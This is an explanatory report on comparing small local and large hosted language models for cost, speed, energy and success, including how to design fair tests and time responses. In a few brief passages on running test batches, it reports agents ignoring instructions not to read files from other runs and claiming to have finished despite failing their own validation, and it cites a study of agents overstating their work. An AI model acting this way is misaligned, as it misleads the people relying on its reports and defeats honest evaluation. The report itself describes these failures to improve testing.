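# Comparing small local language models with large hosted ones on cost, speed and energy

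## What is being compared

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The most capable models are hosted, meaning that they run in data centres, and their operators usually charge for each piece of text that goes in or comes out. Many developers publish the weights of some of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The smaller of these open-weight models work on an ordinary laptop or desktop, with no provider and no charge per request.

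There is no single answer to whether small local language models are cheaper or faster, or use less electricity, than large hosted ones. This is partly because the two tend to differ in several ways at once, and partly because "small" and "local" mean different things in different studies.

### From request to answer

Software first cuts the input into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of a word in English prose, while code, numbers and many other languages break into more pieces. Each family of models has its own vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the vocabulary size of these two open-weight models as 201,088. The same page can therefore have a different number of tokens in two models, so equal prices per token need not mean equal prices per page.

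*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the handling of a request into a wait before processing starts, a prefill phase and a decode phase. The wait matters mostly on shared servers. In prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens together and produces the first output token. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so computing speed is the limit. In decode, the chip produces the remaining output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. Each step takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory, so memory speed is the limit. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens are also produced in decode.

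The two phases share a store called the key-value cache. A model works out what to write next by comparing the newest token with all the earlier ones. This requires two lists of numbers per earlier token in each layer: a key, which the comparison uses, and a value, which holds what the newer token takes over. These do not change once the model has computed them. *All About Transformer Inference* explains that saving them spares the model from repeating its work on the earlier tokens at every step. The cache takes up memory, however, and *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage it, notes that it grows to one position for every token of the prompt and the answer.

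A server can also keep the cache between requests, which is called prompt caching. This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works in a loop, calls tools and sends the whole history back at each turn. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, the average agentic request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for human users, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Most of an agentic request repeats the previous one, and a server that has kept the cache processes only the new part.

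Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision, for example 4 bits each instead of the common 16, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and reduces the data read at each decode step. It usually lowers accuracy, and how much depends on the model and the degree of rounding. Two people running a model with the same name may therefore be using different files. OpenAI avoided this ambiguity with its gpt-oss models by doing the last stage of training with the parameters already quantized.

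Batching means serving many requests at once. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights, and *Batching* explains that this read takes the same work for one conversation as for 32. A server with 32 conversations in progress gets 32 tokens from a single pass and spreads the chip's power over all of them, which considerably lowers the energy used per answer. Batching mainly helps decode, because a single long prefill can fully occupy a graphics processor (GPU), as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) points out. The gain also shrinks as conversations grow longer, since each has its own cache and the chip must read them all. One person using a model on a laptop usually gets no batching.

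### What counts as small

A model's size limits a machine in two ways, and Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, write both down. The memory M has to hold the weights, the cache and the serving software:

M ≥ N_total × b + k × L + M₀

Here N_total is the number of parameters, b the bytes each one occupies, L the number of tokens in the conversation so far, k the bytes of cache per token, and M₀ the software's own share. Speed has a ceiling as well, because a single user's model must read its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, once per output token. If the memory delivers B bytes a second and the software attains a fraction η of that, then

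decode rate ≤ η × B / (N_active × b)

N_total and N_active are equal in a conventional model, but N_active is much smaller in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts per layer and uses 4 at a time, so only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters are active.

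The model's file takes 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB, because the experts occupy only 4.25 bits per parameter. The cache for the longest input the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, adds about 5 to 10 GB, depending on whether the software discards entries the model no longer uses. The total is about 75 GB, far more memory than an ordinary laptop or gaming card has. Yet each token requires reading only about 5 GB, if the parts other than the experts stay at 16 bits. Li and colleagues list a desktop chip, the GB10, with 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 273 GB a second. At that bandwidth, the model could generate at most about 55 tokens a second, compared with about 4 for a conventional model with a file of the same size.

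gpt-oss-120b is large to store but light to run, so whether it counts as small depends on which parameter count and cutoffs a study uses. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) defines local models as those with at most 20 billion active parameters and frontier models as those with at least 100 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b meets the first definition by its active count and the second by its total. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses total parameters, with "small" ending at 15 billion and "large" starting at 70 billion, and lists it as large. Artificial Analysis classes it as medium in *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. The last row below shows how much the total and active counts can differ, using figures from Artificial Analysis' page on the largest open-weight models, *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*.

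| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Local by the limit of Saad-Falcon and colleagues? | Class on the scale of Aubakirova and colleagues | Class on the scale of Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | yes | medium | below medium |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | yes | large | medium |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 552 billion | 16 billion | yes, by active parameters | large | large |

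At 4.25 bits per parameter, the DeepSeek model would still take up nearly 300 GB. Saad-Falcon and colleagues would not call it local in practice, because they treat storage as a separate constraint and check it for each device. But a reader who applied only their 20-billion limit would wrongly count the model as local.

Other papers define "small" by the hardware a model runs on. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper hosted by Nvidia's research arm, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough for one user. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses much the same definition. This definition seems better because it is based on what a buyer cares about, though the size limit changes with the hardware. By the summer of 2026, models of 27 to 30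 billion parameters ran on graphics cards with 24 to 32 GB of memory. For a phone or a basic laptop, the limit is still a few billion, according to *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on making such models more reliable.

By the machine test, gpt-oss-120b is small for someone who owns a 128 GB desktop but too large for a 16 GB laptop, where gpt-oss-20b is about the limit. For gpt-oss-120b, 128 GB is comfortable but not strictly required. OpenAI fits the model on a single 80 GB data-centre GPU, and recent software can keep the rarely used experts in a computer's ordinary memory, though the model then runs more slowly. "Small" therefore means little without the total and active parameters, the precision and the machine.

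### What "local against hosted" bundles together

A local model runs on hardware its user controls, such as a laptop, a workstation or an on-site server. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the user reaches it over the internet. In a typical comparison, the local model also has a few billion parameters and runs on a consumer chip used by one person, while the hosted model has hundreds of billions and runs on a data-centre chip shared by dozens.

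The model, the chip and the number of queries served at once can each vary separately. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran identical models on both kinds of chip, one query at a time, and the data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the local ones. They also estimate what people could save by sending easy queries to a local model, but there the data-centre side serves 16 queries at a time while the local side serves one. That comparison is realistic, but because all three factors differ, it doesn't show how much of the saving is due to the small model.

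A local model can also serve more than one user. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* describes a home machine with two RTX 5090 graphics cards that served eight simultaneous streams of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, at 141 tokens a second each. Providers, in turn, host small models at high volume. *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*, an investor's reading of OpenRouter data, puts gpt-oss-120b at 71.3 billion tokens a day on that marketplace and Gemma 4 26B, a Google model that suits a good home machine, at 50 billion. Anyone thinking of buying a computer to run gpt-oss-120b should probably compare running it locally with using the same model from a provider before comparing it with anything larger.

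Reports of an open-weight boom are also misleading about local use. Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they reached 56% in August on a rival gateway run by Vercel. All of these tokens came from providers' hardware, so the figures show that customers of these marketplaces like open-weight models, but not how many people run one at home. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, adds that marketplace data omits models that run on private machines, so small models will look rarer there than they are.

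Someone who moves from local to hosted models can still use open-weight ones. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes spending £1,500 on two used graphics cards, partly to process sensitive research material. Two years later, he does nearly all his work with large open-weight models from a European provider.

### Success, money, time and energy

Any comparison has to establish whether the model did the task correctly, what it cost, how long it took, and how much electricity it used. None of the four can stand in for the others, and the reason differs for each.

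Electricity is only part of the cost of running a model locally. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the forum r/LocalLLaMA, reports a member's estimate that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home, against $400 from the cheapest provider. The $20 leaves out the price of the machine, while the $400 also covers the provider's machines, staff and profit, so the 20-to-1 ratio measures neither the difference in energy use nor the difference in full cost.

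Power is a poor proxy for energy, since energy is power multiplied by time. Suppose a laptop draws 60 watts and takes 100 seconds to answer, while a desktop graphics card draws 600 watts and takes 5 seconds. The laptop uses 6,000 joules and the card uses 3,000. Elapsed time is also a poor proxy. A machine draws idle power while its agent waits for a slow tool, and while a person waits in a provider's queue, the chip is working on someone else's request.

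Success is the measure people most often leave out, because a bill or a power reading looks complete without it. A local run that fails after forty minutes has used time and energy that, as Li and colleagues observe, no bill records, and someone has to run the task again. A good average success rate may not be enough to make a model useful. Hegghammer reckons that his local model could do about 70% of what he uses agents for, but he mostly avoids it because he cannot always tell beforehand whether it can do a given task.

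The owner of a local machine can measure all four, but a customer using a closed hosted model sees only the price, the time and the answer, and can only estimate the energy.

### Reasons other than cost

Some people would run a model locally even if it were slower and cost more. Li and colleagues describe engineering firms that cannot send customer data or export-controlled designs to a vendor, and whose simulation software is licensed for only one site, so an agent that uses the software has to work there. European data-protection law also restricts the transfer of health records outside the EU. A local model on a laptop also keeps working when the internet connection drops, such as on a train.

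Others want a model that stays the same, and a provider cannot change a file on their own disk. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a system that conducts research interviews. The system supports local models partly for confidentiality and partly because providers update hosted models without notice and can withdraw them, which makes a study hard to repeat. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* reports a case from August 2026, when a developer found that Anthropic's coding tool was quietly treating the "high" setting as a lower one. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this came from an experiment on the company's servers.

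Privacy alone is the weakest of these reasons for running a model locally. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined the consumer programs that people use to run models and treats local execution as only one condition of confidentiality, since the software around the model may keep a prompt in memory or on disk, or expose it through a serving interface. Some hosted providers promise to store nothing, and Hegghammer trusts one of them with his tax papers and his diary. The case for a local model is much stronger where a rule forbids files from leaving the building, and an engineer working under such a rule can only compare local models with one another.

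## Designing a fair test

A test of local against hosted models should start from the decision it will inform. Someone thinking of buying a machine needs to know what it would cost over several years of their own use. A company that wants to move some work off a hosted model needs a success rate for each kind of work. An engineer who can only use a local model just needs to know whether one can do the job. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the US standards agency's draft guidance in January 2026, also puts objectives and tasks first, followed by the runs and then the analysis.

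Before the runs, it helps to write the decision down as one sentence with a number in it, such as "we will move invoice extraction to the local model if it gets at least 95 invoices in 100 right and finishes overnight". This makes it harder to switch afterwards to whichever measure favours the model the tester already prefers.

### Tasks, units and the success check

The test tasks should come from the work the models will be used for. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models on a home-automation program that turns requests such as "turn off the tv" into commands for real devices. They wrote 280 cases covering the program's five kinds of model call, based on two actual buildings, a household and an office. For three of the five kinds, they used the program's own prompts unchanged. One of these prompts includes the building's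 whole list of devices and averages 28,122 input tokens, so a test made of short questions would not have shown how the models handle input of that length.

The test also included requests for devices that only the other building has, where the right response is to do nothing. Such requests need to be tested together with ordinary ones. The smallest model returned an empty list for all 116 device-control cases, so it got all 39 impossible requests right without ever controlling a device.

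The test counts every case equally, but in a real home some kinds of call are far more common than others. Drawing the cases at random from a log of past requests avoids this problem, as does weighting each category by its share of the log.

The next choice is the unit in which to compare cost, time and energy. Tokens work well for comparing two machines that run the same model file, because the work per token is the same on both, but they mislead when the models differ. In the power-electronics study by Li and colleagues, a local and a hosted model both built the same converter simulation, but the local one wrote 102,300 output tokens and the hosted one 6,200. The hosted model could have cost sixteen times as much per output token for about the same output bill. Requests are no better for agents, since that one local run took 153 of them. For single questions the natural unit is the correct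 answer, and for longer jobs it is the solved task. With either unit, the cost, time and energy of failed attempts count toward the average for each success.

A fair test needs an agreed definition of success, so the check has to exist before the first run. Li and colleagues write the criteria, the tolerances and the rules for reading a result in advance, and do not revise them after seeing one. Where they have a reference solution, they first try the checking script on submissions whose outcome they already know. The details of a check can greatly change the result. One simplified measure of electrical distortion gave a few percent for a design whose full spectrum showed about 41%.

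When an answer key turns out to be wrong, Li and colleagues revise the task and run it again, without re-judging the attempt that exposed the error. Kasnesis and colleagues were less strict and changed a few answer keys after inspecting outputs. The changes raised the hosted model's score and lowered those of three local models, which went against their own conclusion. They published both versions of the keys, so readers can check the revision, though a fresh run would have been cleaner.

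### Three arms instead of two

The usual test compares a small local model with a large hosted one, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the machine. Also testing the same small model on a provider's servers makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| Pair of arms | What differs | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Small local and small hosted | Chip, serving software, number of users sharing the chip, network, provider's margin | The effect of where the model runs |
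| Small hosted and large hosted | The model, and the provider if it changes too | The effect of the model |
| Small local and large hosted | All of the above | The total effect of switching, with no way to divide it up |

Li and colleagues had only the two outer arms, and they say in a footnote that serving the same open-weight model on rented data-centre chips would have separated the two effects. In their converter task, the local model spent 77 minutes generating text at 22 tokens a second, and the hosted model spent 2 minutes at 55. If a provider had served the small model at 55 tokens a second as well, its 102,300 tokens would have taken 31 minutes. Of the 75-minute gap, 46 minutes would then be due to the machine and 29 to the model, which needed far more text to reach the same result. Nobody ran that arm, so the split is hypothetical, but it would matter to a buyer because a local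 machine as fast as the provider's would save only the 46 minutes.

The middle arm is difficult because the hosted copy may not be quite the same model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied traffic and measurements from late 2025 on AI Ping, a service that connects users to many providers. Providers of the same open-weight model tended to list similar prices but differed in speed, in the longest input they accepted and in how they reported errors. Providers may also quantize a model without saying so, and the study does not claim that every endpoint served the original weights.

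One option is to rent a data-centre GPU and load the same file that runs locally. This is better for explaining a gap between local and hosted results because it isolates the effect of the chip, but a single renter gets no batching unless they generate the extra load themselves. The other option, which is better for deciding what to buy, is to send every request to one commercial provider. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents overstate what they have done, did this for its open-weight runs through OpenRouter. It fixed the provider for each run and allowed no fallback to others, and the logs of all 200 runs showed that no provider had changed partway. It also ran each model through two providers, which shows whether a result depends on the choice.

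If the local file uses 4 bits per parameter and the provider serves the model at 8 or 16, the first pair of arms mixes the effect of quantization with the effect of location. Running the local file on a rented GPU, or the model at the provider's precision on a local machine with enough memory, would separate the two effects.

### Serving software can decide the result

Every model needs a program to load its parameters, format the prompt, pick each token and return the text. On a local machine the user chooses that program, often without much thought. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, tested models on turning written passages into diagrams of cause and effect, returned as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Of the two local servers he used, llama.cpp enforced the requested structure as the model wrote. The other, mlx_lm, which runs on Apple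 chips, silently ignored the same setting, so the models returned ordinary prose and every test failed. After Leitch listed the exact JSON fields in the prompt, the same models reliably produced valid output.

Equal overall scores can also hide differences. DeepSeek V3.2 passed 70% of Leitch's 53 diagram tests on both servers. Under mlx_lm it passed 17 of the 18 tests on following format rules but only 1 of the 8 on updating an existing diagram, while under llama.cpp it passed 11 of the format tests and 4 of the update tests. Leitch suspects that the servers format prompts differently, but his comparison can't prove it. The two servers also used different 4-bit files, and the best runs had different sampling settings and all used a single random seed.

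In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights, prompts, precision and GPU constant, served one request at a time, and changed only the serving software. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on school maths problems with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Most of the gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama penalises repeated tokens, which harms step-by-step arithmetic, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. It also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing that in a separate test raised the score by 7.4 points.

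Smaller differences remained after they had corrected the defaults. Turning off prompt caching moved the same model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points (seven questions) in Ollama and by half a point (one question) in the opposite direction in llama.cpp. *Attention to Detail* (2026) found that changing settings within a single server, vLLM, could affect accuracy about as much as changing the model's size. Yet many researchers don't report these details. Among 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the software.

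Testing agents adds another source of error, because agents depend on tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding program to do something such as run a test. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same tool request through four servers. Ollama rejected it for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before it reached either model, while llama.cpp ran the same files without an error. vLLM refused the request under its default settings, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as plain text. The agent program then logged Ollama's rejection as if it were the model's reply, so a simple count would have given both models a score of 0% for requests they never received. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt text instead, every reply that Gemma-3-4B produced was a valid call.

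A test should store the server's raw error messages and treat a rejected request as a fault to fix. Reading a dozen raw outputs from each arm before the main batch is also worthwhile, because a score of exactly zero more often means a broken setup than a model that can't do the task.

### The settings to fix and record

Quantization is the best known of these settings, and it reduces accuracy less than people often fear, at least down to 4 bits. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, converted one 8-billion-parameter model into 13 compressed formats and ran each on five benchmarks. The 16-bit original averaged 69.5%. The two newer 4-bit formats averaged 69.2% at about 30% of the original's size, and the smallest 3-bit format averaged 65.5%. The loss depended heavily on the task. On maths, the smallest 3-bit format scored 68.3%, compared with 77.6% for the original, but on a test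 of common sense it lost less than a point.

The number of bits doesn't fully describe the compression either, since another 3-bit format kept 74.1% on the maths test. These results come from one model and may not hold for others. How the developer prepared the model file can also matter. In the home-automation study, the Gemma models had been trained to prepare them for 4-bit compression and the Qwen models had not, so a gap between the two families could come from either the models or the compression.

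| Setting | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The exact file and format name | Two "3-bit" files of one model differ by six points on maths |
| Serving software | Name, version and launch options | The rejections that Tang and Zheng saw belong to Ollama 0.30.8, and a later release may behave differently |
| Context length | The limit the server really applies | A limit of 131,072 tokens stopped one of Li and colleagues' runs before it delivered anything |
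| Reasoning effort | The level, or on or off | Turning reasoning on took one model's success rate from 17% to 67% in the same study |
| Output limit | Maximum tokens per reply and per task | mlx_lm cuts replies off at 512 tokens unless told otherwise, as Leitch found |
| Sampling | Temperature, repetition penalty, random seed | One of Leitch's models fell from 60% to 34% as its temperature, which controls randomness, rose from 0 to 0.3 |
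| Agent software | Name and version, the same in every arm | Li and colleagues fixed the version within each arm, but their local and hosted arms ran different ones |

Some of these are unavailable for a hosted model. Pape and colleagues suggest recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, every parameter sent and any version identifier the service returns. They also suggest repeating important tests, because the provider may make changes without notice.

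Even a complete list does not make runs repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports on eighty multi-step agent episodes with the model, random seed and order of requests fixed. Repeated runs matched token for token without prompt caching, but with caching the output depended on whether the server had the start of the prompt in its cache or computed it afresh. For one 7-billion-parameter model on llama.cpp, this changed the text in 37% of episodes at 16-bit precision and 83% at 4-bit. The changed text isn't necessarily a worse answer. Turning caching off would make an agent far slower than it is in real use, so it is probably better to leave it on, restart the server before each run, and run each task several times.

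Li and colleagues give every model the same task text, tools and limits. Requiring the same tool-call format as well can understate a model's ability. Tang and Zheng found that Llama-3.2 made valid calls 82% of the time in its own format, but only 44% in the plain-text format used for the other models. A sensible compromise is to keep tasks, tools and limits identical, let each model use its documented format, and settle that format on practice cases that are not in the test. Leitch instead tried several settings per local model and reported the best result on the same 53 tests, which favours whichever model had the most attempts.

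### Running the batch

Li and colleagues give a procedure that works for almost any task with a checkable result. Before a batch of runs, they fix the tasks, the success criteria, a set of hidden test conditions, the tools, the version of the agent software and the limit on output tokens. That limit alone can decide whether a model succeeds. Then they list every combination of task, model and configuration, with the number of repetitions. Each run has seven steps.

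1. Check the connection, by making one tool call and confirming that the model responds.
2. Wait until the machine is back at its idle power.
3. Clear the working folder and copy in only the files for this task.
4. Run the agent under the token limit. It sees the task, the tools and the limit, and nothing else.
5. Collect the agent's log, the record of requests, the power readings and the files it produced.
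6. Check the result with an independent script, ignoring the agent's own report.
7. Record the outcome together with the power, energy, tokens and time.

The wait in step 2 ensures that each run's energy total starts from a known state. It also catches a fault Leitch ran into. After a test program crashed or timed out, mlx_lm kept working on the abandoned prompt, and the next request sat in a queue, sometimes for hours. The power reading would show that the chip was still busy. The hosted arms skip this step because they have no power reading.

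Step 3 prevents agents from finding answers from other runs. Li and colleagues enforce such rules in the tools because they found that telling agents not to read old files did not reliably stop them.

Step 6 matters because agents finish confidently whether or not they have succeeded. In one power-system task, the local model submitted its settings even though its own validation showed one of 22 cases failing, and the settings failed one of the hidden conditions. A test that accepted the agent's claim to be finished would have counted the task as solved.

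Each run ends as a pass, a fail, a timeout, a run without a final answer, or an invalid run, meaning that something other than the model broke. Li and colleagues repeat invalid runs up to three times and never count them. If a disturbance could only have made the task harder, such as a slow shared queue, they keep a pass but repeat a failure. This is questionable because it gives disturbed runs a second chance that others don't get. If a model passes half the time normally and 40% of the time when disturbed, a disturbed run ends as a pass 70% of the time under this rule, because 40% pass at once and half of the remaining 60% pass on the repeat. The effect on their results is probably negligible, since they report only two disturbances in the power-system tasks, where the rule mattered. But the rule would favour the local model in a test where its runs were disturbed more often than the hosted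 model's. Repeating every disturbed run, whatever its outcome, avoids the problem.

### How many cases are enough

Because every arm runs the same cases, the results come in pairs, and the pairs carry more information than the two totals. Cases that both models solve, or both fail, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements do. The McNemar test asks how surprising their split would be if the models were equally good, in which case each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With n disagreements, of which the less successful side won k, the exact two-sided p-value is

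p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and any value above 1 counts as 1. By convention, people call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

Kasnesis and colleagues used this test to compare their best all-round local model, Gemma4 26B, with two hosted models from Anthropic. On writing code, Claude Sonnet 5 solved ten cases that the local model missed, and the local model solved none that Sonnet missed, so p = 2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.002. On controlling devices, the split was five to none, so p = 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625.

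| Kind of call | Cases | Hosted model | Solved only locally | Solved only by the hosted model | p | Lowest p possible with that many disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Writing code | 50 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Controlling devices | 116 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Sorting requests by type | 36 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

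When two models are compared on the same test cases, a two-sided sign test counts only the cases where one model beats the other. If the stronger model wins all of these, it needs at least six wins for a p-value below 0.05. It needs eight if the weaker model wins one case, and ten if the weaker model wins two.

The number of test cases needed depends on how often the models disagree. In the device-control test, they disagreed on 5 of 116 cases, about 4%. At that rate, if every disagreement goes the same way, it takes about 140 cases to expect six disagreements and about 185 to have a four-in-five chance of getting at least six. Where disagreements are common, as in code writing, 50 cases can be enough. A pilot of 30 or 40 cases gives a rough estimate of the rate before anyone pays for the full test.

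Running the same cases again shows how much a model varies on those tasks but adds no information about other tasks, so repeats can't replace new cases. Counting individual steps as separate cases is worse. One tiny model in Tang and Zheng's study had a valid-call rate of 85% across all its turns but 34% when averaged over episodes, because a single episode of 41 repeated calls outweighed seven short failures.

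Kasnesis and colleagues also ran ten of these tests, one for each combination of call type and hosted model. Across ten tests, at least one p-value below 0.05 turns up by chance fairly often. The usual strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. The result against Sonnet 5 on code remains significant at that threshold, but the one against Haiku 4.5 does not.

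The other mistake is to read a high p-value as proof that two models are equal. Kasnesis and colleagues describe the local model as statistically indistinguishable from both hosted ones on four of the five kinds of call. But for sorting requests, the local model and Sonnet 5 disagreed on only three cases, too few to produce a significant result however they were split. Showing that a small model is good enough requires stating beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, and then collecting enough cases to rule out a bigger one. This takes more cases than people expect. Even if two models agreed on all 28 cases in the smallest of the five sets, they could still disagree on up to about 10% of such requests in general.

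## Measuring response time

Response time is easier to compare than cost or energy because a clock on the user's machine can time local and hosted models in the same way. But "speed" can mean several things, and a model can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

### What to time

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that, and one divided by it is the generation rate. End-to-end time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token. Suppose a reply of 401 tokens starts after 1 second and finishes after 9. The remaining 400 tokens took 8 seconds, so the time per output token is 20 milliseconds and the rate is 50 tokens a second. For one request,

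end-to-end time ≈ time to first token + output tokens ÷ generation rate

An agent's total response time is the sum of the response times for all its requests, plus any time it spends doing nothing but waiting for tools. In one run by Li and colleagues, the engineering simulations took 64 minutes in all, but the chip was idle for only 26 minutes because the agent kept working while they ran.

Published speeds depend on the definition used. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* changed its definition of "output speed" on 3 November 2026 to output tokens divided by the full duration of the request, including the time to first token. Under the new definition, the reply above would score 45 tokens a second instead of 50, and a 50-token reply with the same start and the same rate would score only 25. October and December figures for the same service can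 therefore differ even if the service has not changed.

The choice of average matters just as much. Suppose 95 calls out of 100 take 1 second and the other five take 30. The median is 1 second, the mean is 2.45, and the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of calls finish, is 30. Someone who asks one question will probably wait a second. An agent that makes all 100 calls in sequence will wait 245 seconds, which is 100 times the mean, so the mean predicts an agent's total time better than the median does. An agent that makes 50 calls also has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one from the slowest 1%.

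Estimating the 99th percentile takes several hundred calls, because in a sample of 100 the estimate depends on the one or two slowest. Someone running a small test can report the median, the mean and the slowest call instead.

### The memory ceiling on local speed

A single user's generation rate can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active parameters, because the chip has to read all of them for every token.

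A conventional ("dense") model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each takes up 13.5 GB, and the computer has to read all of it from memory to generate each token. Nvidia's GB10 desktop chip can read 273 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 20 tokens a second. An RTX 5090 graphics card, at 1,792 GB a second, can generate at most about 133, and an ordinary desktop processor, at about 90 GB a second, at most about 7. The RTX 5070 reads 672 GB a second, enough for about 50 tokens a second, but the model doesn't fit in its 12 GB of memory.

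Measured rates are lower than the ceilings in the table. Li and colleagues timed two models on the GB10, and Joshua8 AI, a small consultancy, timed two in January 2026 on a 300-watt RTX 6000 Blackwell workstation card. The table's ceilings for that card assume a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB a second, which Li and colleagues list for the 600-watt version.

| Model | Chip | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling | Measured by |
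|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, dense | GB10 | about 16 GB | 17 | 10.3 | 0.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Flash-Next, 6 billion active | GB10 | 3.4 GB | 80 | 24 | 0.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, dense | RTX 6000 Blackwell | about 18 GB | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | Joshua8 AI |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active | RTX 6000 Blackwell | about 5 GB | 360 | 159 | 0.45 | Joshua8 AI |

The dense model ran at 10.3 tokens a second against a ceiling of 20, partly because "4-bit" files usually keep some parts at higher precision, so the chip had to read about 16 GB per token instead of 13.5. On the GB10, the dense model took 97 milliseconds per token, including 59 to read the weights. Flash-Next took 42, including about 12 to read the weights. The remaining 30 to 40 milliseconds in each case went on other work, such as the arithmetic, reading the conversation's cache, choosing experts and server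 overhead. Two models can't prove that this remainder is roughly fixed, but if it is, that would explain why mixture-of-experts models fall further below their ceilings. For a rough forecast, it seems reasonable to take 60% of the ceiling for a dense model and 30 to 45% for a mixture of experts. Individual Flash-Next runs still ranged from about 16 to 24 tokens a second on the same device, depending partly on the build of the server software.

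There are two ways to get past the speed limit set by memory bandwidth. One is speculative decoding, in which a small helper guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Li and colleagues cite reported speeds of 40 to 43 tokens a second for Flash-Next on the GB10 using this method in the serving program Strata. Those figures are for short answers with at most 32,000 tokens of context, and the gain depends on how predictable the text is. The other way is to split every layer across two cards that read their halves at the same time, which doubles the bandwidth.

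### Delays that the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling applies only to generating text. The speed of reading the input is limited by arithmetic, where small chips are furthest behind. The device-control prompt in the home-automation study by Kasnesis and colleagues includes a full list of devices and runs to between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Gemma4 26B took an average of 10.1 seconds on a GB10 machine to read this prompt and write a short command, so it read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI, a research group, timed hosted models on inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens and found that every extra 10,000 tokens added 0.13 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5, a rate of nearly 80,000 tokens a second.

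Slow reading also distorts published rates. Kasnesis and colleagues list Gemma4 26B at 21 tokens a second, although the ceiling for its 4 billion active parameters is about 136. They divided tokens by the total duration of the calls, including reading time, and about 70% of that total went to device commands, which produce little text.

Prompt caching removes most of this delay if the start of the input stays the same. In one of the agent runs by Li and colleagues, the context grew to 164,000 tokens, but the server typically had to process only 2,900 new tokens per request, which took a second or two. Caching helps much less with the home-automation prompt. As Kasnesis and colleagues describe it, the user's request comes before the device list, which is the longest part, so a server must process the list again for each new request. Putting the request last would probably make the local model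 much faster, but nobody has tested this.

Without a cache, very long inputs can take many minutes. Leitch ran DeepSeek V3.2, a very large open-weight model, on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. On prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens, the tests averaged 975 seconds each. A second server program crashed on prompts that long because it ran out of graphics memory.

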